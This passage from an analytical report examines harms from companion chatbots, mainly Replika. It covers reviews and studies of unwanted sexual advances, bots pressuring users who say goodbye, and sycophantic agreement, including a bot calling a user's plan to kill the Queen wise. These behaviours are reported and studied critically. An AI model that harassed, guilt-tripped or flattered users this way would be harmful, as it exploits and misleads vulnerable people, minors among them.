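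The argument is weaker as a defence of training a chatbot on upvotes. An adult is entitled to enjoy a flattering reply, but a thumbs-up doesn't mean he wants more flattery for the next year, or wants strangers to receive it through a shared model. He may not know that he is being flattered. Cheng and colleagues' participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. People can reliably report that a reply comforted them, but may be unable to tell whether it was honest.

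Of the 439 people whom Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reached a second time, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. These former users also know the app from experience, but current users' ratings don't include their opinions.

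## Unwanted sexual advances: the reports and their possible causes

App-store reviews include some opinions that ratings of single messages don't, including those of people who have deleted the app. Several hundred Replika reviewers complained of uninvited sexual advances. The complaints began soon after the app's release in 2017 and were most frequent around December 2022.

### From early complaints to the Vice report

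*My Replika Keeps Hitting on Me* (2021), a personal essay on Medium, is a detailed early account of unwanted advances. The writer downloaded the app in March 2020 and set the relationship status to "friend". While joking with the bot about her sourdough starter, she called the starter sticky and musty. A few days later she told the bot she was worried about a friend's chest pain, and it responded with a sexual overture. It later declared its love and suggested role-play. When she came back after almost a year away, it soon described the underwear she might wear to work.

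She wondered whether her own words had prompted the chatbot's behavior. That is possible, but it doesn't easily explain an advance that came days later in reply to a medical worry.

By March 2022 the general press was covering the problem. Taylor (2022) reported in Fortune, in *I downloaded an infamously creepy A.I. bot app*, that some users found their bots "overly flirtatious". She tried the app in "friend" mode and described no advances. Her bot talked about God, its fear of kidnapping and the verbal abuse it had supposedly suffered from other users. One short trial couldn't rule out the behaviour, but it suggests that not every new user encountered it immediately.

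The complaints became widely known through Samantha Cole's Vice article *My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me* (12 January 2023). Cole found that Replika's App Store reviews were mostly positive, but that dozens of people had given the app one star because it flirted too aggressively or sent sexual messages. One reviewer, who claimed to be a minor, reported sexual questions and talk of touching. Cole wrote that users had been complaining of unwanted sexual pursuit for almost two years, but many of the one-star reviews about it were from January 2023.

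Cole also used the app for about a month. While she was on the free plan with the relationship set to "friend", the bot flirted aggressively and asked several times for romantic role-play. After she subscribed and changed the setting to "girlfriend", it sent sexual pictures unprompted. Her test is valuable because she saw the behaviour herself, even in friend mode, which was supposed to exclude it.

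Two of the users she interviewed had tried to correct their bots, with opposite results. L.C. Kent said his Replika claimed to see him naked and expressed anger that he had a boyfriend. He told it he was uncomfortable, thinking this would teach it, but it seemed to try to make him more uncomfortable. He hadn't known that a direct command could stop it, and he deleted the app. A woman called S, a rape survivor, said her bot suddenly described wanting to assault her. She tried to train it to be kinder, and reported that this worked. Neither outcome reveals much about the underlying model, because a bot's replies depend partly on chance and on the last few messages.

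Other outlets soon covered the story. Jezebel's *Replika, the AI Companion Who Cares* mostly retold Cole's findings, so it adds little independent evidence. Futurism cited more reviews from the previous week, some by people who complained about sexual role-play in the free version.

### The Drexel study of 800 reviews

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), of Drexel University, examined the complaints systematically in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*. They collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, dating from September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped 51,730 reviews that were very short or longer than 68 tokens, excluding the long ones to save money on automated labelling. They then used a program that classifies the mood of a text to pick out the 35,105 negative reviews.

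To find relevant reviews, the researchers defined online sexual harassment as unwanted sexual behaviour on a digital platform that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Two human annotators labelled 500 reviews by this definition and agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.994, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 labelled the same 500 and agreed fairly well with the annotators (a kappa of 0.799). GPT-4 did slightly better, at 0.837, but cost too much to run on the whole set. The researchers therefore ran GPT-3.5 on all 35,105 reviews, and it flagged 1,040. The annotators read these, rejected 240 as mistakes and kept 800.

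The annotators did not read the reviews that GPT-3.5 did not select, so nobody knows how many complaints it missed. The 800 also leave out complaints in reviews that were favourable overall, and in the longest reviews, which probably had the most detail.

Two researchers developed a list of 13 codes and practised on three samples, each a tenth of the reviews, until their agreement was satisfactory. One of them then coded the rest. A review could have several codes.

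| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment, with too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |
| Advances that continued despite objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual pictures, or requests for the user's own | 106 | 13.2% |
| Advances that led to an offer of a paid subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Failure of downvotes, stop commands or relationship settings | 85 | 10.6% |
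| Advances very early in the acquaintance | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Worries about privacy or about children using the app | 111 | 13.9% |
| Disappointment that the bot was not a platonic friend | 39 | 4.9% |
| Sexual replies when the user wanted support | 24 | 3.0% |
| The reviewer's own statement that they were a minor | 21 | 2.6% |
| Criticism of the company | 21 | 2.6% |
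| A feeling that the app used to be better | 20 | 2.5% |

Many of the persistent advances came after the user had plainly said "no" or "stop", or had mentioned having a partner. Some users had downvoted the messages repeatedly without effect. One had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent flirting, but the bot flirted anyway. Even some users who had paid for a romantic partner objected that the bot was more sexual or aggressive than they wanted.

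Reviewers repeatedly described the bot sending a blurred but recognisably sexual image, which the app then offered to reveal for a subscription. One person received such an offer by the seventh message. Namvarpour and colleagues found these complaints especially common for version 10.5 of the app and in the months before February 2023.

In some of the most frightening reviews, users reported that their bots claimed to be watching them through the phone's camera. One bot claimed to have recorded a video. The bots could not have done these things, and the researchers thought the claims were probably hallucinations, false statements that a language model generates because they fit the conversation. Some of the frightened users concluded that employees were typing the messages.

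The 21 self-declared minors included one who claimed to be in elementary school. The group expressed disgust more often than fear. Other reviewers reported that sexual role-play continued after they had told the bot they were minors. The researchers couldn't verify any of the ages claimed. Replika's 2023 safety post describes a system that asks users for their date of birth again, or suspends their access, when they mention being underage. Either these reviewers wrote before Luka introduced the system, or it failed to detect them.

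### What the reviews can and can't measure

Reviews like these are good evidence that the behaviour occurred, although individual reviewers may have exaggerated or invented incidents. Hundreds of people described the same few patterns over several years, and Cole then encountered some of these patterns in her own test. The Italian regulator also relied on such reviews.

The complaints are poor evidence of how common unwanted advances were. The 800 complaints make up about 0.5 per cent of all the reviews the researchers collected and 2.3 per cent of the negative ones they searched. Neither figure is the share of users who received an unwanted advance, because most people never review an app, and those who do are often angry or delighted. If one in a hundred recipients wrote one of these complaints, there were 80,000 recipients; if one in a thousand did, there were 800,000. No public information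 favours one assumption over the other. *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, Drexel University's summary for the public, cited the research as suggesting that exposure to such behaviour "is becoming a widespread problem", but complaints about one app can't establish that.

Changes over time are somewhat more informative, because reviewers' habits probably shift less from month to month than a product does. The monthly share of reviews about harassment ranged from zero to 2.97 per cent. Namvarpour and colleagues place the peak in December 2022, although in one passage they give December 2023, which is after their data end in October 2023. The peak came before the Vice report, so the publicity can't have caused it.

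The share of reviews complaining of harassment fell sharply after Luka restricted erotic chat in February 2023. Some of this fall may be an artefact of an increase in other reviews. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* reported a huge spike of one-star reviews from users protesting against the restriction. If 30 of 1,000 reviews concern harassment one month, and the next month has the same number of harassment complaints but 2,000 more reviews about the restriction, the share drops from 3 to 1 per cent.

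### Upvotes from users who wanted romance

Luka trained a shared model on replies that users had upvoted, and many of those users wanted a romantic partner. Kuyda estimated their share at "maybe 40%" in her first interview with The Cognitive Revolution in February 2023. Not all of them wanted sex, but New York Magazine described sexting and role-play as the app's draw. If people upvoted advances more often than small talk, each round of training could have made advances more common for everyone.

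The model's short input could have made this worse. It held only about the last 75 words of the conversation, so unless the app also included the relationship setting, the model had little information about whether the user had chosen a friend or a partner. Upvotes from users with partners would then have made advances more likely in conversations with friends too. A refusal would also have dropped out of the input after a few messages, which may be why so many reviewers had to repeat theirs.

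The dates partly fit this explanation. According to Namvarpour and colleagues, Kuyda wrote on Reddit that Luka had stopped using GPT-3 around January 2021 and that by August the app ran on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on user feedback. Cole's "almost two years" of complaints would also begin in early 2021. But the change of model also meant that a much smaller model was writing the replies and that OpenAI's limits on sexual content, described in The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, no longer applied. Any of these changes could explain a rise in complaints after January 2021.

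There is also evidence that the problem began before training on upvotes, though that training might have made it worse. The Medium writer's bot made advances in 2020, before the first training on upvotes that Luka has described, and a few reviewers had complained of harassment even earlier.

The failed downvotes don't settle the matter either. Other users' upvotes may have outweighed them, or votes may have had no influence on sexual replies at all. In its safety post, the company reported that its better models tended to receive fewer "offensive" flags in A/B tests. If many users had flagged unwelcome advances, those flags would have counted against a more aggressive model, but only users who found the flag could affect the result.

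Namvarpour and colleagues cited research describing Replika's main users as young men, and argued that a chatbot optimised on these men's feedback might suit other people badly. Their own data don't include users' votes or show who voted. New York Magazine also reported that half of Replika's users were women, which casts doubt on the claim that the main users were young men.

Kuyda returned to the podcast about a week after the first interview. (The published transcript swaps the two speakers' names in this part, but the answers are plainly hers.) She said that once erotic use becomes prominent in a product, it is "such a strong pull" that users will drag the product in that direction, but that this had not happened to Replika. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether data from some people's erotic use changed the bot's behaviour for others, or whether such use only made demands on the team's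 time. Kuyda replied that a grandmother discussing her family and a person looking for adult chat did not belong in the same app. She neither confirmed nor denied that data played a part.

Kuyda was mostly talking about product strategy when she described a pull, though some writers have quoted her as if she were describing the training. Earlier in the interview, she had said that users who wanted erotic chat might become more vocal and alienate the rest, which can happen even if no votes are used in training. It remains plausible that upvotes influenced sexual behaviour, and the mechanism is documented, but no one has measured the effect.

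### Twitter data and the growth of generated replies

Luka's engineers first taught GPT-2 to chat by training it on Twitter conversations. In its safety post, Luka wrote that text from sites such as Twitter and Reddit contains unethical and rude behaviour, which a model "inevitably absorbs". The company was describing the industry in general and did not connect its own Twitter data to sexual advances. It has not published how much flirtation that data contained or how well it cleaned the data.

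Some such source must have existed, because a model can't write in a style absent from its training. General web text, which GPT-2 had learned from before Luka used it, would have been enough. This explains advances in 2020 better than upvotes do, but it doesn't explain the increase in late 2022 unless Luka changed the data that year, and there is no record of that. The two explanations are compatible, because training on upvotes can only amplify replies that the model already gives.

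Kuyda stressed a different change. She said on the podcast that Replika had once been 90 per cent scripts and retrieved replies and 10 per cent generative AI, but that generative models now made up 90 per cent of the product. The company had found this much harder to control. Staff can't review millions of new sentences a day before users receive them, as they can with scripts.

The shift from scripted to generated messages could make unwanted advances more frequent even if the model got no worse. Suppose that one generated message in 1,000 is an unwanted advance and that scripted messages never are. If 10 per cent of messages are generated, a user receives one advance in every 10,000 messages. If 90 per cent are generated, the user receives nine. A user who receives 50 messages a day would go from one advance about every seven months to one about every three weeks.

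Namvarpour and colleagues likewise noted that harassment complaints increased as Luka moved to more sophisticated generative models in 2020. They inferred, without direct evidence, that the company was using less scripted text. Kuyda gave no dates for the rise in generated text from 10 to 90 per cent, so outsiders can't compare it month by month with the complaints. If most of the rise was over by 2021, it can't explain a peak in complaints in December 2022. It also can't explain advances that someone at Luka had scripted.

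### Weak filtering

Kuyda said that Luka's first reaction to sexual use, around 2018, was to stop it. The company relented after hearing from people who were disabled, bereaved or otherwise unable to have a relationship. She said it "just kind of let it be there" and concentrated its safety work on matters such as self-harm and minors. The app therefore gave access to "unfiltered models".

That is an admission about what Luka permitted, and it makes weak filtering the best-documented condition that allowed the advances. It doesn't explain why the model generated them. But the cause matters less for a user who had chosen "friend", since a filter on that setting would have protected her either way.

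Luka could apparently recognise sexual content at least some of the time. In 2023 it described a classifier with a category for romantic messages, but did not say when it had begun using the classifier. Several Drexel reviewers also complained that the app detected sexual words and demanded a subscription before the conversation could continue. One wanted to discuss a personal problem that was partly sexual and could not mention it. If these reviewers were right about how the app worked, it blocked free users from raising sexual topics while the bot was still raising them.

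The drop in complaints after February 2023 suggests that filtering mattered. It is the closest thing to an experiment in the episode, because Luka imposed a restriction and the behaviour that reviewers had complained about became rarer. The flood of other reviews could explain some of the drop in the first few months. The filter's success is also weak evidence about the original cause, since a filter would suppress advances equally well whether they came from Twitter, upvotes or a script.

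### Selfies, advertising and the sale of subscriptions

Some of the advances had a simpler origin in a feature that let Replika avatars send selfies. Luka added it in about September 2022, according to an update log that a user compiled. At first only female avatars sent erotic selfies, and male avatars began to in December. Namvarpour and colleagues found that complaints surged around September and peaked around December. There is some doubt about the December date, because Cole could not get erotic selfies from a male bot in a test she published in January.

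Cole reported that users had discovered that the pictures came from a database of illustrations sorted by skin colour and pose. Someone at the company commissioned the pictures, connected them to the chat and decided who had to pay. A language model could not have acquired such a database through training. The documented cause of the complaints about unsolicited pictures is therefore a product decision, although it isn't known whether a script or the model's own text triggered each picture.

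Of the 483 reviews with enough detail to classify (another 317 had too little), 106 (22 per cent) mention unwanted pictures or requests for them, and 93 (19 per cent) describe advances that led to a sales offer. Some mention both. Most mention neither, so selling subscriptions can't be the whole explanation, and it came too late to explain the complaints of 2020.

Luka's advertising changed over roughly the same period. Cole wrote that within the past year the company had begun running advertisements on Instagram and TikTok that blatantly promoted sexual chat. Futurism suggested that the new one-star reviews might coincide with this campaign. The advertising may have increased complaints by attracting people who wanted sex, whose messages and votes then entered the data. It may also have brought in more new users overall, including some who had not seen the sexual advertisements and expected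 a friend. The timing is the only direct evidence for either explanation.

Kuyda said on the podcast that Luka "never built any functionality" around sexual use and had never promoted the app that way. Luka's public-relations firm also said that Replika did not offer sexual interactions. If lingerie pictures count as sexual, which Kuyda disputes, the selfies and the advertisements contradict both statements. Namvarpour and colleagues also reproduced advertisements from the summer of 2024 that promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies and listed Replika as the payer.

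Her best counter-argument was that an openly adult Replika would have earned tens of millions of dollars a month, and that the company had spent its effort on memory, avatars and exercises designed with psychologists. This is a fair response to the claim that Luka set out to build a sex bot, but a weaker one to the narrower charge that it used sexual pictures to sell subscriptions to people who had come for something else.

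### A model update in the winter of 2022 to 2023

The cluster of reviews in January 2023 led some readers to suspect a faulty update. Cole wrote that something had "gone awry within Replika's algorithm". Luka was preparing new models at the time, and it acknowledged in its safety post that larger models can behave worse than small ones without proper guidance.

But the dates don't fit well. In her first podcast interview, in February, Kuyda said Luka was still testing the update that would move its users to better language models, and the complaints had already peaked by then. Luka could have been testing the new model on some users in December, or it could have released another round of fine-tuning without announcing it. Nobody has produced a release note or a comparison of versions to support either idea, so this is the weakest explanation. The selfie explanation covers the same months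 and has better evidence behind it.

### How the causes could be separated

Sexual messages are common wherever people talk to chatbots. The maker of Kuki, a chatbot that is supposed to deflect sexual advances, told Tong that a quarter of the more than one billion messages it had received were sexual or romantic. Replika's bots would therefore have received many erotic messages even with different advertising and no rating buttons. It is harder to explain why the bots started sexual conversations with people who had not asked for them.

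Luka's records could answer much of this if the company kept them.

| Explanation | Present standing | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes | Plausible, with the training documented | Upvote ratios for sexual and other replies, separated by relationship setting |
| Twitter data | Plausible as an origin | The rate of advances from the model before any training on votes |
| More generated replies | Plausible as a multiplier | The monthly share of generated replies, and a label showing which advances were scripted |
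| Weak filtering | Documented as a condition | Filter settings by date and relationship setting |
| Selfies and sales prompts | Documented for the pictures | The rules that triggered each picture, and any A/B tests of them |
| A winter update | Little evidence | Release dates, and complaint rates for users on each version |

Testing old copies of the model would be more informative than any single record. Engineers could sample conversations from 2022 in which the user had chosen "friend", and have two versions of the model continue them, one from just before the training on upvotes and one from just after. Both would run with the same settings and without the filters and scripts. If the later version made many more advances, the training on upvotes would be the likely cause. If both made the same number, the cause would lie in the earlier training or elsewhere in the app.

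## Emotional pressure and agreement with harmful ideas

Users of companion chatbots have also reported nonsexual harms. Some bots pressure users by expressing need, jealousy or hurt, and some agree with false or dangerous ideas. These faults probably have different causes, since rewarding longer chats could encourage pressure, while rewarding user approval could encourage agreement.

### Feeling responsible for a chatbot

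Laestadius, Campos-Castillo and colleagues (2022) studied emotional dependence on Replika in *Too Human and Not Human Enough*, analysing 582 posts about mental health that users wrote on the app's Reddit forum between 2017 and 2021. They used grounded theory, building an explanation from patterns in the posts instead of testing a hypothesis chosen in advance. They found that this dependence differed from dependence on other technology because users felt they had to look after the bot's own needs and emotions. Users who feel this way may keep chatting after they have stopped enjoying it, because closing the app seems like neglect.

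The posts show that some people had this experience, but not how many. People who write about a chatbot on a forum are probably more attached to it than most users are.

Replika's design may have encouraged users to feel responsible for the bot, since its mood depended partly on their messages and gifts. When it described its planned "Relationship Bond" score in its 2023 safety post, Replika said that kindness would help the bots' "overall development and sophistication" and that mistreatment would have the opposite effect. The company wanted to discourage abuse, but the message also makes users responsible for how the bot turns out.

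*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) classifies a wider range of harms, using 35,390 conversation excerpts that Replika users had shared on Reddit. It identifies 13 types of harmful behaviour in six categories. One category, "relational transgression", accounted for 25.9 per cent of the harmful behaviour and covers conduct that would damage a relationship between people, such as disregarding a partner's feelings or trying to control them. The paper also distinguishes four roles the bot could play, from perpetrator, when the bot itself is abusive, to enabler, when it endorses something harmful the user does. Emotional pressure mostly falls under the perpetrator role, and excessive agreement mostly under the enabler role.

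The 25.9 per cent figure comes from conversations that users chose to post, and they have more reason to post a jealous outburst than an ordinary chat. It therefore does not measure the share of all Replika conversations that went wrong.

### How six apps answered a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp avoided this problem by testing the apps directly. They focused on the moment when a user says goodbye, because it is clear then that the user wants to leave.

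The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. A farewell appeared in 23 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5 per cent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. The most engaged users therefore give an app the most opportunities to respond to a goodbye.

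The researchers then sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps. The users were simulated, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". OpenAI's GPT-4o exchanged four messages with the bot before the researchers sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two coders judged whether the bot's answer was manipulative, and they agreed almost every time.

| App | Manipulative answers to 200 goodbyes | Share |
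|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The widely quoted figure of 37 per cent leaves out Flourish. With all 1,200 goodbyes included, the share is 31 per cent.

The most common tactic, found in 34 per cent of the manipulative answers, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In 21 per cent the bot implied that it would suffer, and in 20 per cent it pressed the user with questions. It hinted at something the user would miss in 16 per cent, and described holding the user back in 13 per cent. In 3 per cent it carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. Some answers combined two tactics.

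These categories range from mild to alarming. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. The bot claimed to suffer or tried to restrain the user in at most 129 of the 1,000 answers from the five apps, or about 13 per cent. Readers who think the milder remarks are harmless may prefer this figure, which is still high for people who had exchanged only four messages with the bot.

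### How far the tactics prolonged chats

To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 adults to talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion chatbot they had built on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these answers in a short exchange on a fictional app. The neutral answer differed slightly from the one in the other experiment. Participants rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The table shows the results of both experiments, with these ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

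| Answer to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would quit | Would criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| The bot grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

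All five tactics kept people in the chat for longer. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported that they increased engagement after a goodbye, measured in messages, by up to 14-fold. The figure is that large partly because people who got a neutral answer sent almost no messages. Measured in time, the most effective tactic added about 82 seconds.

In much of the extra conversation, people were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 chats in which the participant sent at least one more message, and in 75 per cent of them the person said again that they were leaving. Forty-three per cent answered politely, and some reassured the bot. When the bot described grabbing the user's arm, a third of those who replied objected, for example by asking whether it was threatening them. An app that counted only messages would record these objections as engagement.

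Statistical analysis suggested that curiosity and anger kept people talking, while guilt and enjoyment did not. Guilt may matter more to someone who has used a companion for years than to someone who met Jessie 15 minutes ago. The team repeated the "one more thing" test with 1,160 people matched to the US population. Those who got the "one more thing" message were more curious than those who got a neutral answer (about 68 against 51 out of 100), but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the neutral group did. The tactic worked equally well after five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations.

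The risk to the company depended on the tactic. Pleading and restraint made people much more inclined to leave the app, criticise it and think that its maker deserved to be sued. The hint about "one more thing" had none of these effects, although it kept people chatting longest. A company that tested farewells for both engagement and complaints would probably keep the hint and drop the pleading. The experiment only recorded what people said they would do after reading one exchange, and none of them had the app.

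De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of curiosity-based manipulation. His team's results are more mixed. People rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they didn't hold it against the app. According to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, curiosity is less effective at keeping people in a chat when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. Warning users about the tactic might therefore partly protect them.

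### Whether the tactics were learned, written or prompted

Nobody outside the companies knows why the bots answered goodbyes this way. De Freitas and colleagues listed several possible causes, including optimisation of the model, instructions from developers and side effects of fine-tuning.

Of the five apps that gave manipulative answers to goodbyes, Chai gave the fewest, even though its published training method treats the last replies before a user leaves as failures. Training on engagement is still a plausible cause of these answers, because Chai may have changed its method by 2025, or its penalty for replies that users retry may have removed the clingiest ones. But the result is evidence against the simple idea that the app that most openly rewards continued conversation also responds worst to goodbyes.

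Some of the pressure may come from the characters. Users write many of the characters on apps like PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, where the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random. If a user has described a character as a possessive boyfriend, the model will probably answer a goodbye possessively, even if nobody trained it to retain customers. This explanation fits Replika less well, because the researchers created a new profile for each conversation there. Replika's 62 manipulative answers more likely came from the model, the company's instructions to it, or scripts.

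Language models also learn from novels and online conversations, in which people often plead with each other not to go. A model could pick up the habit from these, and a company could leave it in place because it didn't reduce usage. De Freitas and colleagues took Flourish's clean record as support for their view that a company's intentions affect how its app behaves. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressuring them to stay, but one example isn't enough to tell which part of its design made the difference.

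To find out why a companion chatbot pressures users to stay when they say goodbye, a company could send the same goodbyes to its model with and without the system prompt, and to versions from before and after training on user data. These tests would not show how the pressure affects someone who faces it every night for a year. De Freitas and colleagues named long-term use and adolescents as subjects for future research.

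### What Replika said about upvotes and agreement

There is better evidence about the cause of excessive agreement, because Replika itself wrote in a 2023 post that its voting system "can cause the model to prioritize likability over accuracy". When users upvote replies that agree with them, the model learns from those votes and "may start agreeing too much". It may then respond positively to a controversial statement that a user made out of anger or curiosity, or to test the bot.

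This is the most direct public statement linking Replika's ratings to a fault in its replies. The company had access to the votes and the models, and had little to gain by inventing a flaw in its own method. The claim is also plausible because Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering replies more highly. But the company wrote only that voting can have this effect, and it gave no figures or examples of replies before and after training. It also said that designing the model to align with the user was another cause.

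In the post's best-known example, a user types "I'm not good enough" and Replika may agree instead of offering support. The company said this happens because the model takes the words literally and misses the unspoken request for comfort that a friend would hear, though the example is often taken to illustrate the effect of upvotes.

Upvotes could have taught the model this reply indirectly. Few people would upvote a bot for agreeing that they were worthless, but they might upvote "You're right" after complaining about a boss or a sister. A small model trained on thousands of such exchanges might learn to agree with whatever the user had just said, including self-criticism. Downvotes on the cruel replies would not have corrected the habit if Luka was still using its 2021 method, which ignored downvotes. This account is an inference, and the company's own explanation may be enough.

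Better use of downvotes and flags would help when a bot agrees that a user is worthless, because the user notices and can object. Agreement that a user is right to cut off his family needs a different remedy, because he may be pleased and give the reply a high rating, which would conceal the problem.

### The Windsor Castle case

The most serious known case of a Replika bot endorsing a user's plans is that of Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas Day 2021, Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act and other charges. In October 2023 a judge at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning with treatment in a psychiatric hospital.

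The court heard that Chail had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual, with a Replika bot he called Sarai. He had created it about three weeks before the break-in. When he told the bot that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this wise.

Henriksen and colleagues describe the attempt as having had the chatbot's support. The messages do show support, but they don't establish that the bot caused the attack. Chail wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre of Indian civilians by British troops at Amritsar. He had earlier applied for posts with the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards, hoping to get close to the royal family. He was psychotic by the time of the break-in, but the judge found that he had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. The bot failed to challenge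 his resolve and may have strengthened it, but nobody can know whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

The link to ratings is weaker still, because no public evidence connects the replies Chail received to other users' upvotes. According to Kuyda, the app was by then using a small model fine-tuned on user feedback, so the replies are consistent with the fault the company later described. They are also consistent with ordinary role-play, in which "I'm an assassin" is a normal opening line and a model with about 75 words of context is unlikely to distinguish fiction from a real plan.

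### Training a model to be warm

A model may learn to agree too much even if nobody rates its replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendly style is enough to cause this. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer without changing its content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o.

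The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models had error rates between 4 and 35 per cent, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest for general knowledge, at 4.9. (The paper's abstract speaks of increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.)

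The researchers then added a personal remark to each question. When the remark expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the original models', up from about 7 points without a remark. The gap narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

A mistaken belief had a similar effect. When users included a wrong answer in their question, such as that the capital of France is London, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users also added an emotional remark, the difference was 12.1 points. This combination is common in conversations with a companion chatbot, where an unhappy user might write that everyone at work hates him and ask whether he should resign.

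Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The warm models had evidently kept most of their knowledge but used it less reliably in open conversation, a problem that a developer who ran only the standard tests would have missed. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

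The team's July 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had already reported the main result. It found that sadness nearly doubled the gap from a baseline of 6.8 points. The version published in Nature in April 2026 uses the 7.43-point baseline, which makes the increase 60 per cent. It also adds GPT-4o to the cold-training test and softens its title from "makes them less reliable" to "can reduce accuracy".

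The study attached a sentence expressing sadness to factual quiz questions, so the results don't show how often real companion apps mislead sad users. Commercial developers may also train for warmth and accuracy together. Ibrahim and colleagues thought their estimates might be too low, because companion apps train on more intimate conversations, or too high, because users may rarely combine a personal disclosure with a factual question.

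Even so, the experiments complicate Replika's explanation. Luka wanted a warm companion and also trained the bot on upvotes. Either could have made it more agreeable, so removing the ratings might not have solved the problem. The same difficulty arises with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### Replika's countermeasures

In the 2023 post, Replika described several defences besides its filters and the curated answers it added in 2022, after Chail's conversations. A "Get Help" button above the text box offered nine choices, such as "I am having a panic attack" and "I can't sleep". Choosing "I'm in crisis" showed a warning that the app was not designed for emergencies, along with the US suicide-prevention hotline or a list of hotlines elsewhere. Most of the other choices started scripts that the company had prepared with cognitive behavioural therapists. The app could also start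 these scripts automatically when it detected a related message. When a controversy arose suddenly, staff could write fixed answers without waiting to retrain the model.

Scripts are a sensible defence against the worst replies because they don't rely on the model's judgement, but they only run if the app recognises the danger or the user taps the "I'm in crisis" button. "I'm not good enough" contains no alarming word, and a man who believes he has a mission is unlikely to tap the button. The company was looking to larger models, which could detect more complex patterns in language, to catch subtler messages like these.

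The company did not propose to rely less on upvotes. It planned to let users regenerate replies, but this would have added similar feedback, and the bot would have become more honest only if users preferred honest replies to agreeable ones. The post also contains no measure against emotional pressure. Two years later, Replika's bots still responded to almost a third of the researchers' goodbyes with some form of emotional pressure.

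## The Italian order of February 2023 and the law since

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, so it examined whether Luka had a right to use people's data and whether it kept children out, not whether users' votes were making the bot worse. In response to the investigation, Luka later gave an unusually specific account of how it trained on reactions, and in 2025 the Garante opened an inquiry into the training itself.

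### The evidence and the findings

The Garante based its order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), on three kinds of evidence. Journalists had tested the app and reported risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The Garante had made its own checks, and reviewers in the two main app stores had complained of sexually inappropriate replies.

The sign-up process asked for a name, an email address and a gender, but not an age. If a user said they were underage, the app did not block them, and the bot gave replies that the authority considered plainly unsuitable for children. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, but Luka's terms of service banned only those under 13 and let older children use the app with a parent's permission.

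The Garante also considered Luka's advertising, which presented Replika as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and cope with stress. It reasoned that features which act on a person's mood could increase the risks to someone already fragile. This part of the order bears most directly on lonely adults, but it is thinly supported, because the Garante inferred the risk from Luka's marketing and cited no research on users' health. The experiments on brief relief from loneliness suggest that the same features can also help, at least for a while.

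### Six articles of the GDPR

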